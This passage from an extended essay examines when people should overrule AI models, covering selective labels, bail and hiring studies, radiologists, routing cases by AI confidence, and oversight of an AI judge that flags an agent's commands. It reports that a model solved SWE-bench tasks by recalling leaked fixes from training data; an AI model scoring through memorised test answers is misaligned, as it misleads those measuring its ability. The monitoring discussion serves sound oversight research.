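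D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the second problem as a student, while advising a company that made small loans. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those default, a rate of 10%. An AI would have approved 700. The officers approved 550 of those 700, of whom 40 defaulted, and refused the other 150. If all 150 would have repaid, the AI's default rate is 40 out of 700, or 6%. If none would have, it is 190 out of 700, or 27%. The records can't show whether the AI is better than the officers, and another million applications handled the same way would leave the range just as wide. Its width depends only on how many of the AI's approvals the officers refused.

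*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) evaluates a bail algorithm even though outcomes are recorded only for defendants whom judges released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm can notionally jail the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. That leaves 80 released defendants whose outcomes are all on record, and researchers can compare their crimes with those of the strict judge's 80. The method can't test the release of people whom even lenient judges jail.

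In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42.0% fewer people without increasing crime. It also reduced the share of African Americans and Hispanics in jail. Judges may have aims that this calculation leaves out, but they predicted what defendants would do much less accurately than the algorithm, even though their own decisions had produced the data. This is a problem for the idea that people should judge the cases where data mislead. Human knowledge of how the data arose was essential, but researchers used it to design a comparison rather than to judge individual defendants.

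Inconsistency makes human experts less accurate than formulas, but it can also supply some of the evidence needed to correct them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studies this in the screening of job applications. If recruiters always reject a certain kind of applicant, nobody finds out how such people would perform, and an algorithm trained on the recruiters' decisions will repeat their prejudice or make it worse. But if the recruiters are inconsistent enough to let some of these applicants through, the algorithm can learn that the prejudice was wrong.

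### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also distort the records that people later use to check it. A doctor who predicted typhoid, and infected his patients while examining them, made his own predictions come true. More often, a useful warning later looks false because people acted on it.

Suppose the company's AI judge flags 200 of the agent's commands in a month, and 60 of them (30%) would do harm. Engineers look carefully at flagged commands and stop 57 of the 60. The other 143 commands run, and three do damage. Anyone who checks the log will find that only 2% of the flagged commands that ran were harmful, and may conclude that the judge raises too many false alarms. If the company retrains the judge on this log, the judge may learn to stop flagging the commands that most need flagging.

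The pneumonia model would have had the opposite problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that patients with asthma are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. A model retrained on the resulting deaths would rate asthma as dangerous, doctors would go back to treating it intensively, and the next set of records would make asthma look safe again. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as a general weakness of models built only to predict, which are "sensitive to changes and reactions."

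The company can avoid this problem by recording each flag and what the engineer did about it, then running a sample of the blocked commands on a copy of the system where they can do no damage.

### A coding test with leaked answers

The scores that companies use to compare AI models are data too, and somebody has to know how they were produced. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug and the code from before it was fixed, and automated tests then check the model's repair. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three people reviewing each one. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

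OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults, the first of which is in the tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. About 82 of the examined tasks had serious problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 tasks are perfect. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

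The second fault is that the bugs and their fixes were already public, so some of them were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

Faulty tests lower the scores and leaked answers raise them, and the total gives no hint of either. Nor does a pass mean that the code is good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on four maintainers from three of the projects, who reviewed repairs that the automated tests had accepted. As the title indicates, they would have turned many of them down. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

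Engineers found the faulty tests by reading the tasks one at a time, with at least six engineers on each. The search for leaked answers relied mostly on AI. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task, trying different ways to get them to reproduce the original repair, while another model assessed how much they revealed. All three could reproduce at least some repairs or task descriptions. AI systems can therefore do some of the work of finding out that data are misleading.

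### Theories and data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg give a more general reason to expect people to do better in this regime. They argue that people reason from theories about what causes what, while AI extrapolates from the data it has seen. Felin and Sako make the same argument in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* and call the human ability "counter-to-data" reasoning. They say an AI can't go far beyond past data because its output depends on them. A person can disbelieve the data, form a theory about why they are wrong, and run an experiment to get better data.

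Their example is the founders of Airbnb, who thought people would pay to stay in strangers' homes even though investors and hotel experts saw no evidence for it. The founders theorized that the obstacles were trust and matching guests with hosts, and that a website with ratings could overcome both.

This is a good description of how people sometimes discover that everyone else is wrong. But the Airbnb story is weak evidence that they are generally good at it, because it suffers from selective labels. We hear about the founders who ignored the data and succeeded, but not about the many who did the same and went bankrupt. Felin and Sako have better evidence in a study of venture capital, which found that investors who rely on data tools choose start-ups that resemble earlier ones, and that these are less likely to become major successes.

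Their evidence about AI is out of date. It includes word puzzles that models got wrong in 2024 and the original ARC test, on which people outscored OpenAI's o3 that December. GPT-6 Astra has since mastered ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. The argument that AI is limited to past data also applies better to a trained formula than to an agent that can run its own experiments.

### How well language models reason about causes

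On at least one kind of causal problem, most language models now reason better than people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested only cases in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, a parcel may be late because the warehouse ran out of stock or because the van broke down, and learning that the van broke down makes a stock shortage less likely. People tend to adjust too little for this, and they often treat one cause as evidence for the other even when the two are unrelated. Most of the language models made neither mistake, although changes in wording affected the smaller and older ones.

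*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve AI agents harder problems, each with a story, a table of data and a causal question, and scored their answers against the hidden model that had generated the data. In one story, whether farmers irrigate depends partly on a subsidy and partly on how easily water passes through their soil, which nobody has measured. The soil also affects erosion directly, so adjusting for the recorded variables can't separate irrigation's effect on erosion from the soil's.

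All twelve agents could work out from the stories what caused what. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that unanswerable questions could be answered from the data. Even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the rest. On the more realistic of two exams, it passed 96% of the pass-or-fail tasks, which included tests of knowing when to decline, while the others passed between 59% and 81%.

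These exams supply the causal question. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the right question themselves. Each agent could adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments to discover why a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward was performing badly. The data contained traps of the kinds described above. In some systems a confounder reversed the apparent effect of a control, and in others a filter had removed part of the record.

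GPT-6 Astra found a repair that worked and explained it correctly in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Astra's score rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see its full history instead of only its own notes and the latest result. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found nearly as many working repairs as Astra, but could not explain them well. When Chen and colleagues asked specific causal questions about similar hidden systems, several models were right at least 96% of the time.

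Current models are therefore good at using causal evidence once someone has pointed out the problem, but much less reliable at deciding what to investigate. People could make that decision instead, but neither *CausalDS* nor *ACED* tested people on the same tasks, so we don't know that they would do better. *ACED* also assigned causes at random, which made general knowledge useless. In the pneumonia case, general knowledge makes the asthma rule look absurd, and current language models have plenty of it. A hospital could ask a language model to list the weights in a simpler model that make no medical sense.

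### Knowing that data mislead and knowing the right answer

Once someone has found a flaw, they can usually adjust the model to account for it, as the pneumonia researchers did with the asthma weight. An engineer who knows that colleagues click through prompts can add a sentence about this to the AI judge's instructions. The person's advantage lasts only until they pass on what they know, as with the therapist's knowledge of home oxygen.

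The person may also know that the data are wrong without knowing the correct answer. Caruana and colleagues say that a doctor could set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive. With the invented numbers in the table, a weight of zero would give a patient with asthma about the average risk, roughly 11%. That is better than 7% but still well below the true risk with ordinary care, which is 25%. To choose the correct positive weight, someone would have to know how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, and it would be unethical to withhold treatment to find out. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model could be worse, because related facts such as wheezing might take over part of asthma's misleading weight.

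The hotel manager is in a better position. They know that higher prices don't fill rooms. They probably don't know how many guests an extra $10 would drive away, but they can find out by varying the price at random for a few weeks in each season.

For the deletion request, the engineer's knowledge of the log stops the company from trusting tens of thousands of meaningless approvals, but it doesn't show whether anyone needs the files in this folder. With the log discounted, the request belongs with the cases that have little or no data, and the engineer may be guessing as much as the model. Either of them could check when someone last opened the files and ask the owner. The company could also keep a copy of every deleted folder for 90 days and count how many folders people ask for, which would provide its first data on outcomes. It would still have to remember how it collected the data, because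 a folder of tax records that somebody opens only in April would seem unneeded if it were deleted in autumn and the count stopped after 90 days.

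## When a human should overrule the model

The manager who hears by phone about a recalled face cream and the engineer who knows how colleagues click through prompts both have good reason to reject a model's answer. To benefit from what they know, the company has to let people override the model, which means replacing its recommendation with their own decision. But people also override models when they know nothing useful, so the benefit of allowing overrides depends on how often people make them and how often they are right.

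### The arithmetic of overrides

Take decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a refund answer matches the policy, and suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Reviewers override the AI judge in a share *v* of all cases, and a share *h* of those overrides is right. With only two answers, every right override corrects a mistake and every wrong one turns a correct verdict into a mistake. Accuracy therefore changes by

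*v* · *h* − *v* · (1 − *h*) = *v*(2*h* − 1).

Overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right. If reviewers override 20% of the model's verdicts and are right 40% of the time, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If they override 2% and are right 80% of the time, it rises by 1.2 points.

Getting half of the overrides right is hard when the model is good. In the company's test, the AI judge made 145 mistakes in 5,000 verdicts. Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of these mistakes and objects to 5% of the 4,855 correct verdicts. The reviewer corrects 116 mistakes but makes 243 new ones, so only 32% of the overrides are right and accuracy falls from 97.1% to 94.6%. Even someone who caught all 145 mistakes would lower accuracy by also overturning more than 145 correct verdicts. Any override rate above 5.8%, twice the judge's error rate, must therefore lower accuracy.

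Dawes, Faust and Meehl described the same problem in their 1989 article. Clinicians who could override a formula found too many exceptions, and their changes introduced more errors than they corrected. The psychologists thought clinicians might do better if they overrode formulas less often, but added that nobody had studied this properly.

The break-even point moves when one mistake is worse than the other. If letting a harmful command through is 20 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, an engineer who stops commands the model approved helps overall if more than one in 21 of them is harmful. An engineer who releases commands the model blocked helps overall only if more than 20 in 21 of them are harmless. The company could reasonably let anyone stop the agent but allow very few people to release what an automatic check has blocked.

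### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough study of real overrides. It examines 37,855 bail decisions that 62 judges made in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

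For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm behind the scores adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, including the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a court officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, with rates of 12% for recommendations to release and 54% for recommendations to detain.

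Angelova and her co-authors could not just count how many overrides were right, because the records hold no outcomes for jailed defendants, a problem known as selective labels. A judge may also override the algorithm because they want to release more people in general, not because they disagree about who is dangerous. To deal with this second problem, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% it rated safest.

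To answer it, they relied on the near-random assignment of defendants to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. Among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge might release 80%, another 90% and a third nearly all. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved. They drew a straight line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. Repeating this for other scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

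About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Releasing everyone would have led to a lower misconduct rate than the actual 15.9% among released defendants, though not fewer incidents in total.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. That is about six people, and the standard error of the estimate is 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or twice as high. The results also depend on extending the lines to 100%. Without assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines did not have to extend far, and other ways of drawing them gave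 similar results.

Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. Years of experience, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Only past police work did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

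The groups also used the algorithm's facts in almost the same way. The researchers showed this by training a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts, much as Goldberg did with his clinicians. The two imitations performed about equally well, but the stronger judges did better than their imitation and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In lens model terms, the stronger judges noticed something real that the algorithm's facts left out, while the weaker judges mostly added inconsistency.

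Some of that inconsistency is easy to recognise. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a good sign of risk. They were more willing to release people the court officer had warned about in writing, even though those warnings are a good sign of risk. Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved after such cases. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money.

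Stronger judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often, so some of their advantage may have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from better predicting who would get into it.

### Exceptions in hiring

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long a new worker stayed, because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

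The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a better rating, such as a yellow over a green. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers with similar pools of applicants. They should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions only when an interview had revealed something important. At the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

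However, the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would look like someone who ignored the test. Like the bail study, this one compares people's overall records, so neither gives a value of *h* for the formula.

The two studies differ on whether frequent overriding is itself a bad sign. In hiring, managers who made more exceptions did worse, but in bail, a judge's override rate did not predict performance. Angelova and colleagues also cite research that found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

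### Blame and the choice to follow a recommendation

People may also follow or reject a model's advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky's bail system. Judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk, but in June 2011 the state began recommending that they not require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, yet judges' lenient decisions in these cases rose by 50%.

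Part of the increase came from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new from the prediction in those cases.

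The likely explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with whoever wrote it, while a judge who overrode it bears the responsibility alone. Albright infers this from the pattern of decisions and did not measure blame directly, but research on elections supports the idea. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges running for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the recommendations more often under public pressure did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

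A model's output has less influence in some other settings. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The officers saw only that score, with no indication that another model disagreed, so the experiment tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect decisions, not whether a warning about uncertainty would help.

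When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The results rule out an effect much larger than one point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect could still have raised an applicant's chances by a quarter. The researchers could not tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but disregarded small differences.

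Kentucky's judges got an explicit recommendation, while the admissions officers got a rough guide to which files deserved attention. This may explain why the judges responded so much more, though the two settings differ in many other ways. If so, the company should expect more agreement when a screen shows "approve" than when it shows a risk of 3%, even if both come from the same prediction. An engineer who clicks "approve" after the AI judge has approved can blame the AI judge for any mistake, so the click is weak evidence that the engineer checked anything.

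### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Bail judges saw the algorithm's advice and the additional facts together, which makes it hard to tell how useful each was. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, separated the two in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had certain conditions. Along with each X-ray, they saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray.

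Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answer. The specialists had also seen the history, which may have favoured anyone else who had it.

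On average, the AI's estimates made no significant difference to the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists did take them into account, and the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But the AI made them more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range.

Extra information can't make someone's predictions worse on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been making a mistake. To find it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the way they changed their minds:

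log *O*₁ = *b* · log *R* + *d* · log *O*₀.

*O*₀ is the odds that the radiologist assigns to a condition before seeing the AI's estimate, and *O*₁ is the odds afterwards. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. *R* is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates *R* after allowing for everything they already know.

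The radiologists departed from this in two ways. First, in the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. This alone would only have made the AI less helpful. Second, they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, and this error caused the damage.

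Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, and it also gives 20%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%. But someone who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will think it more than doubles the odds (*R* = 2.25) and arrive at 36%. Using the weights from the experiment gives 27%, which is still too high. Similarly, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

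Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most X-rays should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They warn that this may not hold for generative AI. A current model could read the clinical history and explain which features of the image led to its assessment, which might help a radiologist realise that they had already counted the same shadow. But the risk of counting evidence twice applies equally to text. A reviewer who finds a refund answer slightly odd may become much more suspicious on learning that the AI judge also flagged it, even though the same clumsy sentence prompted both judgments.

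### Fewer overrides and written reasons

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer overrides. If reviewers are right less than half the time, this reduces the damage, but it improves on the model only if they keep their best overrides and give up the rest. A reviewer who makes 100 overrides and gets 40 right makes 20 more mistakes than the model alone. If they drop half of their overrides at random, they still make about 10 more. To do better than the model, they would have to know which of their objections are sound, and clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

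The evidence for a limit is thin. The hiring study supports one, the bail study doesn't, and the judges who deferred more before elections got no better results. None of these researchers set a limit for some people but not others, so the conjecture from 1989 remains largely untested.

Requiring a written reason might help reviewers separate sound objections from vague unease, because "the manufacturer recalled this product today" is easier to write than "something feels off". But a specific reason can still be worthless. A bail judge, for example, could have sincerely written "lives out of state". Having to explain an override also makes it more work than agreeing, so people who worry about blame may keep quiet even when they are right.

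None of the studies above tested written reasons. The nearest evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm's recommendation. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that the staff were still less likely to follow the algorithm when its displayed score was wrong. Staff can evidently make good overrides even when they need approval, but this doesn't show that the approval requirement improved their overrides.

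Written reasons for overrides would be most useful as data. Suppose the company's reviewers override 100 refund verdicts, and auditors later check them all. In 40 cases the reason was a product recall, and 36 of those overrides were right. In the other 60 the reason was the answer's tone, and 15 were right. In total, 51 overrides were right and 49 were wrong, a net improvement of only two verdicts. If the company had accepted only the overrides about recalls, the net improvement would have been 32 verdicts.

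### Giving the observation to the model

The company can ask the person what they have noticed and add the answer to the model's inputs, instead of letting the person decide. The person then doesn't have to weigh that fact against everything else, a task Einhorn's pathologists did badly. Angelova and colleagues recommend something similar for bail, where an algorithm could include the facts that the stronger judges used.

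In the radiology experiment, researchers fitted a formula that combined the AI's estimate with that of a radiologist who had seen the clinical history but not the AI's output. The formula scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, which gives an idea of the possible gain. The radiologists knew something the AI did not, and the formula made better use of that knowledge than they did. The company can copy this by having reviewers write down their observations before they see the AI judge's verdict, so that they don't count the same flaw, such as a clumsy sentence, twice.

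The radiologists, however, did not know that a formula would use their estimates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might behave strategically if they did, and leave this question for future research. A radiologist who is 70% sure that a patient is ill, and who thinks the formula gives human opinions too little weight, might report 95%. The formula's weights would then be wrong for the estimates it received.

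A language model can take account of a broken leg where a formula can't, but it may also give too much weight to a confident but mistaken note. The company should therefore include some false notes when it tests the judge.

### Choosing who may override

If a few people have good judgment about exceptions, the company could let only them override the model. The bail study provides some support for this, because the judges' skill lasted. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between performance in the two was 0.64, after adjusting for statistical noise. A judge whose earlier record suggested a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it later.

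Picking out the individuals is much harder. The judges had about 600 cases each on average, but the estimates were still too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge performed. The company could not have chosen individuals by experience either. Radiologists' experience and unaided accuracy also did not predict who would benefit from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic view of their own accuracy, so it may be better to test how realistic that view is.

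The company would need a long record for each reviewer. Someone who is right in 60% of their overrides needs about 100 of them before the record clearly differs from coin-flipping. At an override rate of 2%, that takes 5,000 cases, so keeping overrides rare delays finding out who should make them. Luck can also make a reviewer look skilled. If 60 reviewers flipped coins for 100 overrides each, the best would probably be right about 62% of the time.

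The method of imaginary cases gives some protection against this. Suppose reviewers are typically right in 40% of their overrides, and the company gives that rate the weight of 30 cases. A new reviewer who gets 12 of 15 right has a raw score of 80%, but the combined estimate is (12 + 12)/(30 + 15), or 53%. That is promising, but not yet a reason to let them override the model freely. No one in these studies tested the effect of restricting overrides to the people with the best records.

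To build up records faster, the company could slip AI verdicts that auditors have already checked into the reviewers' queue, choosing a set with far more mistakes than usual. It would then have to interpret the scores with care, because a reviewer's overrides are right more often when more of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose half of the 200 planted verdicts are wrong, and the reviewer from the start of this section catches 80 of the wrong ones and objects to 5 of the correct ones. In this test, 94% of their overrides are right. In the real queue, where fewer than 3% of the verdicts are wrong, only 32% of their overrides would be right.

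## Assigning cases by the AI's confidence

Bail judges and hiring managers who could overrule a model at will often did so in the wrong cases. Routing removes that choice by setting a rule in advance for which cases go to a person and which stay with the AI. The simplest version, which *Prediction Machines* calls "prediction by exception," sends people only the cases on which the AI has low confidence.

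### When it pays to ask a person

For a given refund answer, let *a* be the chance that the AI judge's verdict is right, *h* the chance that a reviewer's verdict would be right, and *c* the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a wrong verdict. If all wrong verdicts are equally costly, the company should send the answer to the reviewer when

*h* − *a* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $40, so *c* is 0.05. If the AI judge has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer has an 80% chance, asking the reviewer saves $4 on average and is worth the $2. If the reviewer's chance is 73%, asking saves only $1.20, so the company should keep the AI's verdict. If the AI has a 55% chance and the reviewer 52%, the company should still keep the AI's verdict even though the AI is close to guessing, because the reviewer is less likely to be right.

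The company has to estimate *a* and *h* for each new case. One family of methods for doing this is called "learning to defer". *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version. Software learns from past cases that include the AI's answer, a person's answer and the right answer. Keeping a case with the AI brings a loss of 1 if the AI is wrong. Sending it to the person brings a loss of *δ* for their time, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The expected loss is therefore 1 − *a* for keeping the case and *δ* + 1 − *h* for sending it, so the software minimises expected loss by following the rule above, with *δ* as the cost of asking. Most research on these methods sets *δ* to zero, which ignores the person's time. If reviewers have time for only a fixed share of the queue, the best policy is to send them the cases with the highest *h* − *a*.

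A confidence threshold is cruder because it requires an estimate only of *a* and treats *h* as a constant. If reviewers were right 80% of the time on every kind of answer and *c* were 0.05, the company would send them every answer on which the AI judge's confidence was below 75%. But answers that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, so the best threshold is usually lower.

### What confidence has to reveal

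How much routing can achieve depends on how the person's mistakes overlap with the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the "opportunity" as the share of cases that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, and the "risk" as the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. A perfect router's accuracy would equal the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. A real router improves on the AI only if it sends people more opportunity cases than risk cases.

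The opportunity to improve accuracy through routing depends on how often the reviewer and the AI judge fail on the same answers, as well as on how accurate each is. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. If they fail on the same answers, routing gains nothing. If they never fail on the same answer, a perfect router would make no mistakes, so the opportunity is 20 percentage points.

Errors that differ help only if the router can find them, which requires the AI's confidence to be informative. A threshold treats confidence as an estimate of *a*, so confidence also has to be well calibrated. The company can restore calibration with audited cases. If answers with 90% confidence turn out to be right 80% of the time, it can relabel them as 80%. But relabelling can't help if the judge is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Researchers therefore also measure the chance that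 a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, a score like the one for the pneumonia models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Checking this requires audited cases that a person and the AI have judged separately. Suppose that, among answers on which the AI judge has low confidence, only the reviewer is right in 25% and only the AI in 15%. In a sample of 50 such answers, that ten-point difference could easily arise by chance. The company would need about 160 for the difference to be twice its standard error. If 15% of all answers are low-confidence, it would have to run the judge on more than 1,000 to find them, which it can do for refunds but not for oxygen machines.

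A threshold also misses errors the AI makes with high confidence, such as the payment model's error on withdrawals. Routing by confidence is therefore most useful where outcome data are plentiful and new cases resemble the old ones.

### A successful test on fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a confidence threshold on a real oversight task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The task was to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

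The AI fact-checker, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the researchers took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. This confidence score was fairly well calibrated.

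They also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, to judge the same sentences without the AI's help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Using the human majority verdict where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict everywhere else, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

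The whole gain came from 280 sentences. The table works out the number of correct verdicts from the published percentages.

| Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or lower | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| The other 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

Combining the 200 correct human verdicts in the first row with the AI's 1,513 in the second gives 1,713 correct out of 1,918, or 89.3%. Both did worse on the 280 sentences than on the rest, people by 11 points and the AI by 32. Routing beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74, so setting the threshold at people's overall accuracy of about 0.8 would have given no benefit.

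The 30 extra correct verdicts required about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences. Participants averaged about 25 ratings an hour, so each extra correct verdict took roughly two hours of human time. A company would want to know how much a wrong verdict costs before paying for that time.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so they may have slightly overstated it. When they later collected fresh human ratings and kept the threshold, the combination reached 90.3%. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the original ratings, but the second test used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

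### How AI assistance misleads people

The AI had already searched the web for these 280 sentences, so making people repeat the search seems wasteful. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, one working alone and the others seeing different parts of the AI's output. Individual raters working alone were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. No other form of help made a significant difference.

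The reason is overreliance on the AI. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, raters working alone scored 71.3%, those with only the evidence scored 79.3%, and those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts scored 84% to 86%. But on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, raters who saw all of this did significantly worse than people working alone, as did those who saw just a verdict and a confidence level. Raters with only the evidence scored 64.0% on these sentences, slightly above the 61.5% of people working alone. Overreliance is especially harmful on low-confidence cases because so many of the AI's verdicts on them are wrong.

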